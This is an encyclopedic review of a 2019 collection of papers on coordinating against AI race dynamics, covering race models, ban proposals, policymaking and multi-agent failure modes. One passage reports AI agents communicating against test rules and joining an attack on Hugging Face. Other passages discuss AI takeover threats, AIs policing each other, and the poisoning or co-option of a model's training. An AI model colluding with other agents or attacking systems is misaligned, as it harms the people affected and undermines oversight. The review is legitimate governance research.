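# "Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy", edited by Roman Yampolskiy and Allison Duettmann

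## The special issue, its editors and their case for coordination

*Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy* is a collection of ten papers by fourteen authors on how people, institutions and AI systems might coordinate to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The papers came out between December 2018 and July 2019 as a special issue of *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, a journal from the open-access publisher MDPI. In April 2020 MDPI reprinted them as a 206-page book, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020).

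Most earlier work on AI safety dealt with the technical problem of building a system that reliably does what its makers want. The collection is about how the makers, and later the systems, behave toward one another. Coordination here means any arrangement in which separate actors adjust their actions to reach a result that none would reach alone, such as a treaty, a shared safety standard or an agreement between companies to test for longer. The editors hoped above all to prevent race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to move faster and take less care because each fears another will finish first.

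### Editors and origins

In 2019 Roman Yampolskiy was a tenured associate professor of computer science at the University of Louisville, where he had founded and still ran a cybersecurity laboratory. Allison Duettmann worked at the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes new technologies and studies their dangers. She coordinated its technical programs and researched existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

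Yampolskiy had already co-edited a special issue on superintelligence, which the journal Informatica (2017) published on 29 December 2017. In *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"*, Carey, Maas and colleagues (2017) sorted the issue's seven papers into four that describe the strategic landscape and three that propose research. Their subjects included suffering on an astronomical scale, life extension and the mammalian roots of human values. None of the papers was mainly about coordination between developers. Nell Watson, a co-editor of the 2017 issue, and Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who wrote for it, appear again in the 2019 collection.

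The interest in coordination came from Foresight. The institute held a yearly strategy meeting on AGI, and 72% of respondents to its survey wanted the 2018 meeting to deal with coordination, especially between the great powers. About fifty people attended, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In the white paper that followed, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues compared a possible race to AGI with the nuclear arms race and the space race, and concluded that it might be harder to manage than either. Hardly anyone wants a nuclear attack for its own sake, whereas AGI could be profitable. Bombs and rockets cost so much that only governments could enter those races at first, while AI research was spreading cheaply and mostly in the open. Satellites can spot an enrichment plant or a launch site, but a dangerous AI project is hard to tell from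 a harmless one.

Duettmann and colleagues also cited more hopeful findings from a 2017 survey by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who counted 45 projects aiming at AGI. Just over half were in the United States, few had military ties, and many shared staff or worked together. Duettmann and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete, low-stakes matters to set precedents for harder ones. They put much weight on trust between individual researchers because they thought Congress, the White House and the courts would largely ignore the issue in the near future. They also warned that no agreement could succeed if the parties' computers were open to attack.

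The call for papers followed. Foresight Institute first announced a deadline of 31 January 2019, which the editors later extended to 31 May. The journal published each paper as soon as it had passed peer review, so the first, which Yampolskiy himself co-wrote, appeared on 27 December 2018, before even the original deadline. The last reached the journal on 31 May and came out on 31 July 2019. In order of article number, the ten papers are:

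| Authors | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ziesche and Yampolskiy | How could people protect AI systems that may be able to suffer? | Found a science of AI welfare on the model of animal welfare science, and base policy on it |
| Umbrello | How can designers build shared values into AI? | Use value sensitive design, a method that brings the values of those affected into the whole design process |
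| Turchin, Denkenberger and Green | How could anyone make every AI on Earth safe, rather than one? | By a ban, one controlling AI, a network of AIs that police each other, or a merger of humans with AI; it is too early to choose |
| Manheim | How do AI systems fail because of what other agents do? | In five ways, from accidental steering to direct hacking, some of which already occur |
| Watson | What if machines came to hold stricter morals than humans? | They might try to stamp out human wrongdoing, even by war |
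| Perry and Uuk | How does the policymaking process affect which AI policies are possible? | Enough that AI governance needs a subfield to study it |
| Yamakawa | Can a society of AI agents keep the peace? | Yes, if a system for managing goals assures each agent that the others' goals are acceptable |
| Gruetzemacher | How should researchers forecast AI that would transform society? | Combine expert judgment and maps of possible scenarios in one framework |
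| Carlson | What would keep AGI from harming humans? | Twelve rules, many of which rely on blockchain, a shared record that is hard to tamper with |
| How | How can education authorities oversee several AI tutoring systems at once? | Pool the systems' data and use a statistical model to predict pupils' test results |

### Three reasons to study coordination

In their preface to *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) give three reasons for the field's turn toward coordination, which they call multiplier effects, pragmatism and urgency. Duettmann had made much the same case, without the labels, in her summary of the Foresight meeting.

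"Multiplier effects" refers to the extra time that coordination gives developers. Safe AI requires solutions to hard problems of ethics, engineering and security, and developers who coordinate can slow down until they have those solutions instead of racing and perhaps cutting corners. The argument depends on the unstated premise that developers would spend the extra time on safety. There was reason to doubt this. Duettmann and colleagues had themselves observed that safety research lags behind capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure and so does less to win a researcher jobs and grants. If those incentives persist, developers may spend most of the extra time on capabilities.

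Who slows down also matters. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Dafoe (2018) defined a technology race by the large gains that come from being ahead of rivals. He thought it plausible, though in need of study, that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. If so, a careful leader who pauses alone reduces the margin that allows it to be careful.

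In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain why companies might fail to slow down together even when all of them would prefer it. Suppose one company cuts its safety spending to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so the rivals cut their safety spending too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but every system is riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem. Drug companies also gain from being early to market, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. On that account, extra time is useful, but it needs to come with something that makes companies lose money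 when they are careless.

Askell and colleagues asked for less than a general slowdown. By cooperation they meant that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety and goes on competing in everything else. They expected this to be likelier when:

- companies trust one another;
- all of them gain a lot if all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that cheats gains little;
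- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

They suggested that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, share research problems, open their work to oversight and reward those who keep to safety standards. They acknowledged that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, which may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They added that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, in which case a single pause would achieve little and any restraint would have to last.

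The editors' second reason is pragmatism: researchers have long studied coordination, history offers cases with high stakes, and many of the relevant actors are already known. All of this is true, but its value depends on how closely the old cases resemble the new one. Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on advanced AI when they see a strong interest in an agreement, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, risk little if the other side cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. He judged AI less promising than other fields on the last four, and thought AI might do better only on shared interest and trust. His assessment considerably weakens the editors' argument and Foresight's comparison with nuclear weapons and space. Those earlier cases were also contests for relative advantage, but AI lacks several of the features that made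 arms control enforceable.

A closer precedent comes from biology. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their work on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines under which research resumed. This shows that scientists can stop voluntarily and start again. But these were researchers in one discipline, while an agreement on AI would have to bind companies that compete for customers and states that compete for power. The number of actors might also grow. The Foresight group thought it unlikely but not impossible that even small organizations could one day afford to build AGI.

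The editors' remaining reason is urgency. They claimed that races between major powers were slowly emerging and that there was still a "window of opportunity" to shape relations between the actors. The first claim had some support in 2018. Duettmann and colleagues pointed to the tariff dispute between the United States and China and to military competition in AI. The second is harder to assess because the editors did not say what would close the window or when. Dafoe gave two arguments for it. He described relations between China and the West in 2018 as fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races, though that could change. He also noted that people may find it easier to promise to share future wealth while nobody knows who will own it.

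However, one of Dafoe's conditions is that the parties agree on what a deal should contain, which is hard when nobody yet knows what the technology will look like. Early on, the parties may be willing to bind themselves but not know to what, and later they may know but no longer be willing. The governments that mattered most also did not seem ready to use the opportunity. The Foresight group expected inattention in Washington, and it reported that most Chinese AI researchers thought AGI too distant to merit serious attention to its particular risks. The case for starting work early is still reasonable, but it is stronger for norms and habits of consultation than for a detailed treaty.

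### The unilateralist's curse

The editors also wanted the book to map the field, so that researchers would avoid what the editors call scenarios of the unilateralist's curse, "in which different efforts duplicate or, unbeknownst, counter, other promising efforts". The term comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who use it to mean something else.

In their account, several actors can each take a step alone, all of them want only the common good, and each estimates the value of the step with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most will see that it is. But one is enough to take it, and the one who acts will be whoever overrates it most. The more actors there are, the likelier it becomes that somebody's error is large enough. Write V for the true value of the step, N for the number of actors, and F for the cumulative distribution of their errors, which are independent of one another. The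 probability that at least one of them takes a harmful step is then

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a single actor mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so rises to about 50% with four actors and 58% with five, even though no one in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The same logic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a good step, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

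The remedies follow from the model. Actors can share what they know, or demand stronger evidence before they act. In one example with four actors, each should proceed only if it estimates the step's value at more than one standard deviation above zero. Actors can also defer to a law, a vote or an agreed decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor such conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. They answer that failures may be less memorable than successes, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up the concession.

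A laboratory that released a system all its rivals had judged too dangerous would be a case of the unilateralist's curse. A survey of the literature would do little to stop it, because people often go on disagreeing after they have seen the same facts. Two research groups that unknowingly do the same work have a different problem. They waste effort because they lack information, and a map of the field is a good remedy. They need not disagree about whether the work is worth doing, and neither imposes a harmful result on the other. Efforts that counter one another come a little closer to the curse, since Bostrom and colleagues mention costly struggles between actors who keep undoing each other's work. But those actors disagree, whereas the editors have in mind people who do not know of each other. Duettmann used the term more aptly in the 2018 white paper, when she hoped that meetings would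 help safety organizations trust each other and converge on common norms.

The curse also differs from race dynamics, although both can lead someone to act too soon. Racing developers take risks because they fear losing, so changing their incentives helps. Better incentives would not help with the curse, because everyone involved already means well.

### What the editors requested and what arrived

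Yampolskiy and Duettmann's call for papers, *Artificial Superintelligence*, listed 29 suggested topics. Some papers closely matched these topics. Gruetzemacher wrote on forecasting, Carlson on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically), Perry and Uuk on ways to influence policy, and Turchin and his co-authors on race scenarios and strategies. Other papers had little to do with the list. It does not include the welfare of AI systems, and How's study of tutoring software in five schools is at most loosely related to it.

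The list also included the game theory of coordination, historical precedents and an analysis of the relevant actors, but the collection has little on any of them. Carlson names game theory as part of the last of twelve rules, and Turchin and his co-authors discuss changing the number of teams in a race, but no paper models a game between developers, with moves and payoffs, to work out what they would do. No paper takes a past case of coordination as its subject, although the Foresight group had asked for more research on nuclear weapons in particular. Nor does any paper chart who was trying to build AGI and what each of them wanted. Perry and Uuk come closest, with their theories of how governments make policy. The editors' argument from pragmatism therefore appeals to precedents and known actors that the book hardly examines.

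Several people who worked on these questions had been at the Foresight meeting. Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had helped to build a formal model of an AI race, Jeffrey Ding had studied China's AI strategy, and Baum had made the survey of AGI projects. None of them wrote for the special issue, and Yampolskiy is the only one of its fourteen authors on the meeting's list of participants. Few people worked on AI governance in any case, and Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, described it as a field in its infancy. Institutes and companies published much of the early strategy literature as reports, including Dafoe's agenda and the paper by Askell and colleagues.

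### Reception

After the reprint came out, the Foresight Institute held two online talks about it, a week apart. It billed the first as a presentation of chapters by Manheim and Watson, with the editors due to introduce the book. Ziesche and Carlson spoke at the second, and in the invitation to it Foresight reported that people had stayed long after the first talk ended to keep talking. There appears to be no review of the book as a whole, and there is no reliable citation count, partly because MDPI asks readers to cite each article separately. The journal's page for the special issue records 75,503 views, which counts visits and gives little idea of how many people read the papers.

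## Papers on the AI race, worldwide safety measures and policymaking

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, one of the ten papers, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) look for measures that would keep every AI on Earth from being dangerous. To judge how competition affects safety, they rely on a model of a race between developers from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

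### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5, while team B has 0.7 and 0.2. A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.5, so B wins although it is less capable. The risk of disaster is 80%, compared with 50% if A had won.

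How careful the teams are depends on what they want. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and skill matters more than risk-taking when μ is high. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

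The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), with a ceiling of 1. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these risks of disaster, for two teams and then for five:

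| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% / 80% | 0% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Only its own | 67% / 83% | 56% / 72% | 3% / 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% / 83% | 42% / 67% | 10% / 22% |

The race is always safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more (a higher μ). It is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised the authors. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes less care when a rival is close. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

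Turchin and his co-authors report that fewer teams mean less risk and that teams are better off ignorant. They leave out the exception to the first claim, but this does little harm to their argument. They don't recommend adding teams, and the groups of developers they go on to discuss would share their results openly, in which case extra teams raise the risk. They estimate that there are very roughly 100 AI teams, with about ten companies doing most of the research, and think that is already enough for several powerful systems to appear at once.

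*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a second model from that period to examine whether governments should step in. In the model, careless developers work k times as fast as careful ones but suffer a setback with probability p. When the prize is close, developers as a group do better by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/k. But developers who copy whoever is doing well settle on care only if p is above 1 − 1/(3k). If carelessness makes work 1.5 times as fast, regulation therefore helps when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful anyway, and below it, requiring care would leave them worse off as a group. To use this result, a regulator would need a fairly good estimate of the risk, which nobody has for superintelligence.

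### Local and global solutions

Turchin and his co-authors call a safety measure local if it makes one AI safe and global if it keeps every AI from being dangerous. Even a perfect method for aligning an AI with human values is only local, since another laboratory can ignore it. It becomes global if a treaty spreads it or if the first AI to use it gains power over all others. Turchin and his co-authors sort global solutions into four groups.

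The first option is to have no advanced AI. Governments could ban it through a United Nations agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, or restrict something scarce that developers need. The best candidate was chip factories, of which the world had about 200. The main danger is enforcement, because an effective agency would need the right to use force, perhaps even nuclear weapons, and would amount to a world government. The paper rejects cruder methods, such as destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, because they could cause mass starvation and would probably only delay the problem.

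Another possibility is one AI that stops the others. The paper's example is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, a system somewhat smarter than people that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep order while humanity worked out how to build something better. Critics had already pointed out that making the nanny safe means solving nearly all the problems it is supposed to postpone. Turchin and his co-authors add that a country that builds an AI to shut down everyone else's gives its rivals a reason to attack first.

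Having many AIs would provide safety because they would monitor one another and jointly stop any that tried to seize power, much as an immune system attacks a cancerous cell. Because their goals would differ, a single mistake in one AI would also do less harm. An open network of AI teams could grow into such a system. But openness also helps a team that uses the others' shared results while hiding its own, and one AI might release a deadly virus before the others could react.

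Finally, humans could be part of the AI, through brain implants, digital copies of human minds or organizations in which people and machines work closely together. The danger is that a stronger AI emerges within such a system and no longer needs the people. This group fits poorly into the paper's scheme, which classifies solutions by the number of AIs. In Eric Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many narrow tools do the work of a superintelligence without any of them pursuing goals of its own. The paper lists this proposal under both "one AI" and "humans inside AI".

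### The case against a ban

Turchin and his co-authors dismiss a ban on AI in one sentence. They argue that it would be unethical because people would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective because the pressure to build it is intense.

The ethical argument against a ban is weak because the paper never weighs the lost benefits against the chance of extinction from going ahead. The argument also contradicts the paper's own ranking of outcomes, in which a world without AI is one of three acceptable levels. A ban can also be narrower than the one the paper rejects. In a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence only. He would keep narrow systems, even superhuman ones, to cure diseases and solve other specific problems.

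Yampolskiy argues that nobody could control a general superintelligence, because control would have to last forever, through every improvement, attack and malicious user, without one failure. He compares this to a perpetual motion machine, and says he reached this view after almost a decade of work on the problem. The comparison is not a proof, and his standard is strict, because whether a single failure would be fatal depends on how much power people had given the system and what else could stop it. But if he is right, this undermines the argument in the preface he wrote with Duettmann, which valued coordination for giving developers more time to make AI safe. More time would not make control possible, so developers could only coordinate on not building the system.

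Others want a ban that could be lifted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Supporters acknowledge that a ban would have serious drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists among its own drawbacks the loss of useful capabilities, some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

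The claim that a ban would be ineffective is stronger. When the interviewer asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy replied that not doing things is easy. That is true of one laboratory, but he also accepted that a laboratory that stops alone gets replaced, so all must stop together under pressure from the United States and China. A ban therefore needs the kind of coordination that the collection set out to study.

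Turchin and his co-authors prefer solutions that could spread through the market. In their conclusion, they name three: AI services of Drexler's kind, cheap ready-made AI "mind-bricks" with limited abilities, and safety sold as a service, like antivirus software. The last idea has an advantage in the race model, because a developer gains little by going without safety if it can buy it cheaply and without losing speed. However, someone must first have a product that works, and Yampolskiy knows of no method that would control a superintelligence. Turchin and his co-authors also acknowledge that a buyer could use a perfectly obedient AI for harmful ends.

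AI services have a different weakness, which is that they may turn into agents. The paper itself cites the argument that tools tend to become agents because agents are more efficient, and developers have since built many agents. The market solutions are also less mild than they look, because most of them still rely on some form of AI police to become global. According to the paper, AI services would provide a basis for "ubiquitous surveillance". Such a system might need nearly as much political agreement as a ban.

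Duettmann's later work is closer to the many-AI solution. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), written with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, she favored voluntary cooperation among many humans and AIs that keep one another in check over control by a single power. One recent incident counts against assuming that AIs will restrain each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated against the rules of a test, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. However, these agents all came from one company, and Duettmann's proposal relies on a variety of AIs.

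### Why good policies may fail

*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) argues that most proposals leave out how a policy gets adopted and carried out. It uses Goertzel's surveillance system as an example. A government that wanted to build the system would have to get the plan through the legislature, keep it intact while agencies carried it out, and hold it to its original purpose for years. Many sound proposals fail at one of these steps, so there are far fewer feasible policies than good ones. Perry and Uuk call for a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study this process.

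Perry and Uuk follow a policy through the stages of a standard textbook account, from agenda setting to evaluation, and apply a theory to most of them. For the early stages they use the multiple streams framework, under which a government acts when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together and someone is ready to connect them. These windows of opportunity are rare and close quickly, as one did when Bill Clinton's administration failed to pass its health reform. For adoption they use the advocacy coalition framework, in which alliances with shared beliefs compete over years. Members rarely change their basic values but compromise more easily on procedures and rules. They also borrow Theodore Lowi's idea that the type of policy determines the politics around it. For example, a basic income to cushion job losses would divide the whole country, while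 safety standards for AI would mostly occupy regulators, experts and companies.

They cite research on implementation that found policies succeed when, among other things, their instructions are clear, their supporters stay organized, and later policies or economic changes do not push them aside. Clear instructions are hard to write for AI risk because much of it has not happened yet.

Perry and Uuk use these theories to advise reformers to think about which policies to attempt first, prepare for events that draw public attention, build coalitions, and gain decision-makers' trust by working on present-day AI problems. They add that framing wins arguments. Campaigners against armed quadcopters got little coverage until they called the weapons "slaughterbots" and made a film. Much of the paper consists of questions, and it ends with a list of nearly forty. Perry and Uuk concede that scholars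 have heavily criticized the stage-by-stage account, and they leave out international agreements, which matter most in a race between states.

The European Union's AI Act ran into the sort of trouble that Perry and Uuk predicted. The legislature adopted a policy before anyone had the means to carry it out, and its opponents got a second chance to change it. The Act became law in 2024 and imposed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, starting in August 2026 for most of them. Before then, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. An amendment then moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

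But the process did not weaken everything. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, a harm with visible victims and a simple remedy. The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers took effect on schedule in August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Perry and Uuk's theories help explain these differences, but a legislator in 2024 could not have used them to predict which parts of the Act would be delayed.

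### Race strategy in 2025 and 2026

Later work on the race deals mainly with the United States and China. Turchin and his co-authors had warned that a bid for a single dominant AI might provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. It assumes that states will see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival whether or not the rival controls the result, that they can find out about the project, and that sabotage is fairly easy. Spies could corrupt a model's training, hackers could attack a datacenter's cooling, and missiles could destroy the building. Building datacenters underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave them vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

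They conclude from this that no state can expect to finish such a project undisturbed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the major powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Yet their scheme works only if states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary datacenter, and a state that can't may bomb the wrong building. To help with this, they propose inspections, some of them by AI. If those inspections work, they also remove much of the objection to a moratorium.

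Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They grant the assumptions of the race's supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But a superintelligence that could defeat any army, they argue, would give rivals a reason to strike before it was ready. Its makers could also lose control of it, which would be disastrous, and even if they kept control, a few people could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

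If states understand this, each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this "trust dilemma" with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. The conclusion depends on how bad a successful race would be for the winner, which nobody can measure.

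Katzke and Futerman also expect verification to be feasible, because a superintelligence project would need the largest datacenters. Their view is more hopeful than that of the 2018 Foresight report, but they admit that their argument would fail if developers could spread training over many sites.

Uuk returned to the subject in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), co-authored with Roussel, Lauwaert and others, which calculates when a moratorium serves a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, while pausing carries no risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely. Unlike the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse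 than a rival's victory.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. When the states are unequal, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up. Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, writes that no state has an interest in uncontrollable AI and that all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. In the model, this is true only if governments rate the danger highly enough.

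The moratorium in this model is only a pause. When both states observe it, one of them still wins the race, with a superintelligence that is perfectly safe. The result therefore supports stopping until safety is solved, but it offers little support for Yampolskiy's permanent ban, under which nobody would win.

Roussel and his co-authors cite polls, open letters and official measures, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, as evidence that governments are coming to see the danger. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Perry and Uuk had asked in 2019 whether a new administration would undo its predecessor's AI policy, and Roussel's 2026 paper lists elections among the factors its model omits.

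Companies may be able to slow down without a treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when slowing down is in companies' own interest. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can happen, and faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but does not guarantee it.

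In the 2013 model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that information about rivals can instead help prevent a race, because a firm in their model can respond when it sees its rival speed up. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival reacts. The longer this delay, the harder it is to keep both firms from racing.

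## Papers on groups of AI systems: failures, peacekeeping and blockchain rules

Three of the papers examine what happens when many AI systems act at once, whereas the editors' preface is about the companies and governments that might race or cooperate. The "many AI" solutions that Turchin and his co-authors describe rely on AIs keeping one another in check, which they can do only if they neither interfere with each other nor join forces against people.

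### How AI systems fail because of one another

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018; journal version April 2019) starts with how a single AI system can fail by optimizing a metric, a quantity it can measure, instead of the goal that the metric stands for. The two usually move together in ordinary conditions but diverge when the system optimizes the metric hard. For example, one program that was supposed to sort a list returned an empty list, which counted as sorted.

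Other agents' actions can also make an agent's metric diverge from its goal. Manheim calls it a multi-agent failure when an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, even if none of them intends harm. He lists five kinds of multi-agent failure.

In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect. Manheim's threshold model shows how this can happen even when they all want the same thing. Each agent controls one quantity and uses its size as a metric. The value of their shared goal is the total of these quantities, up to a limit T. Above T, the total counts as a loss.

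Suppose the limit is 12 and there are five agents. If each adds 2, the total is 10 and the goal is worth 10. If each adds 3, the total is 15 and the goal is worth −15. Every agent sees its own metric improve from 2 to 3. None could have passed the limit alone, and none could foresee the loss, because each sees only its own contribution. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets that each watch their local stock until their combined catch collapses the whole population. Publishing the running total would help only if somebody knows the limit, and Manheim notes that people often discover such limits by exceeding them.

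His real example is from 2011, when two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. One seller's program set its price just below the other seller's, while the other's program set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and about 55 rounds would take a $50 book to that level. The case shows that very simple programs can produce a runaway result. It fits the threshold model poorly, though, because each program could see the other's price and there was no hidden total. The harm was also slight, since nobody was likely to pay that much.

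A coordination failure occurs when agents clash although their goals are compatible. Manheim gives the example of scientists who compete for grants. In his model, agents bid for shares of a resource and then use their remaining money to exploit it. Suppose two teams have 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half of the resource and has 9 left for research. If both bid 6, each still gets half but has only 4 left. This waste can occur even if the teams want exactly the same thing.

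The other three kinds involve an opponent who exploits a victim:

- In adversarial optimization, the opponent looks for situations that the victim's model handles badly. A chess program, for example, may choose openings that its opponent plays poorly.
- In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence, as when a seller posts fake reviews or discourages unhappy customers from writing real ones.
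- In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer that the victim runs on and changes its objective, data or output. Someone might alter the labels in its training data so that it learns the wrong lesson.

### Whether such failures are unavoidable

Manheim argues that failures of this sort are in some sense unavoidable. An agent in a group needs a model of the other agents as well as of the world, and that model will always be incomplete. He illustrates this with poker. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and each extra player multiplies the number roughly a thousandfold. Once the betting starts, players must also interpret one another's bets and judge which are bluffs. Manheim also cites a result from control theory, which implies that a controller whose model is simpler than the system can control it only imperfectly.

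But an imperfect model is not necessarily dangerous. In July 2019, a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, although it used a heavily simplified model of the game. In the threshold example, limiting each agent to adding at most 2 keeps the total safe even if the agents know nothing about each other. Manheim himself cites work on self-driving cars, for which engineers can write formal safety rules because they understand the physics of collisions so well.

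He also argues that the more optimization changes a system, the further the system moves from the conditions in which the agents learned their models. An opponent can also look for places where a model is wrong. Agents will therefore tend to run into the worst errors in their models rather than random ones. This is most dangerous when agents push hard toward a limit that nobody has measured and move too fast for people to step in.

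Manheim's conclusion is less pessimistic. He writes that designers can mitigate or avoid these failures if they anticipate them. He describes the failures up to 2019 as minimally disruptive but expects them to get worse as agents become more sophisticated. Several remedies help with only part of the problem. An AI that picks at random among its better options, instead of always taking the best one, is less likely to overshoot a limit but no better protected against an opponent. Human oversight was already too slow for many systems.

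### A later classification

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call Manheim's paper the most similar earlier work to their own. The 44 authors find his focus on over-optimization helpful but think that it does not capture every risk. They classify failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong |
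|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate |
| Conflict | Different, though all could gain from cooperating | They fail to cooperate |
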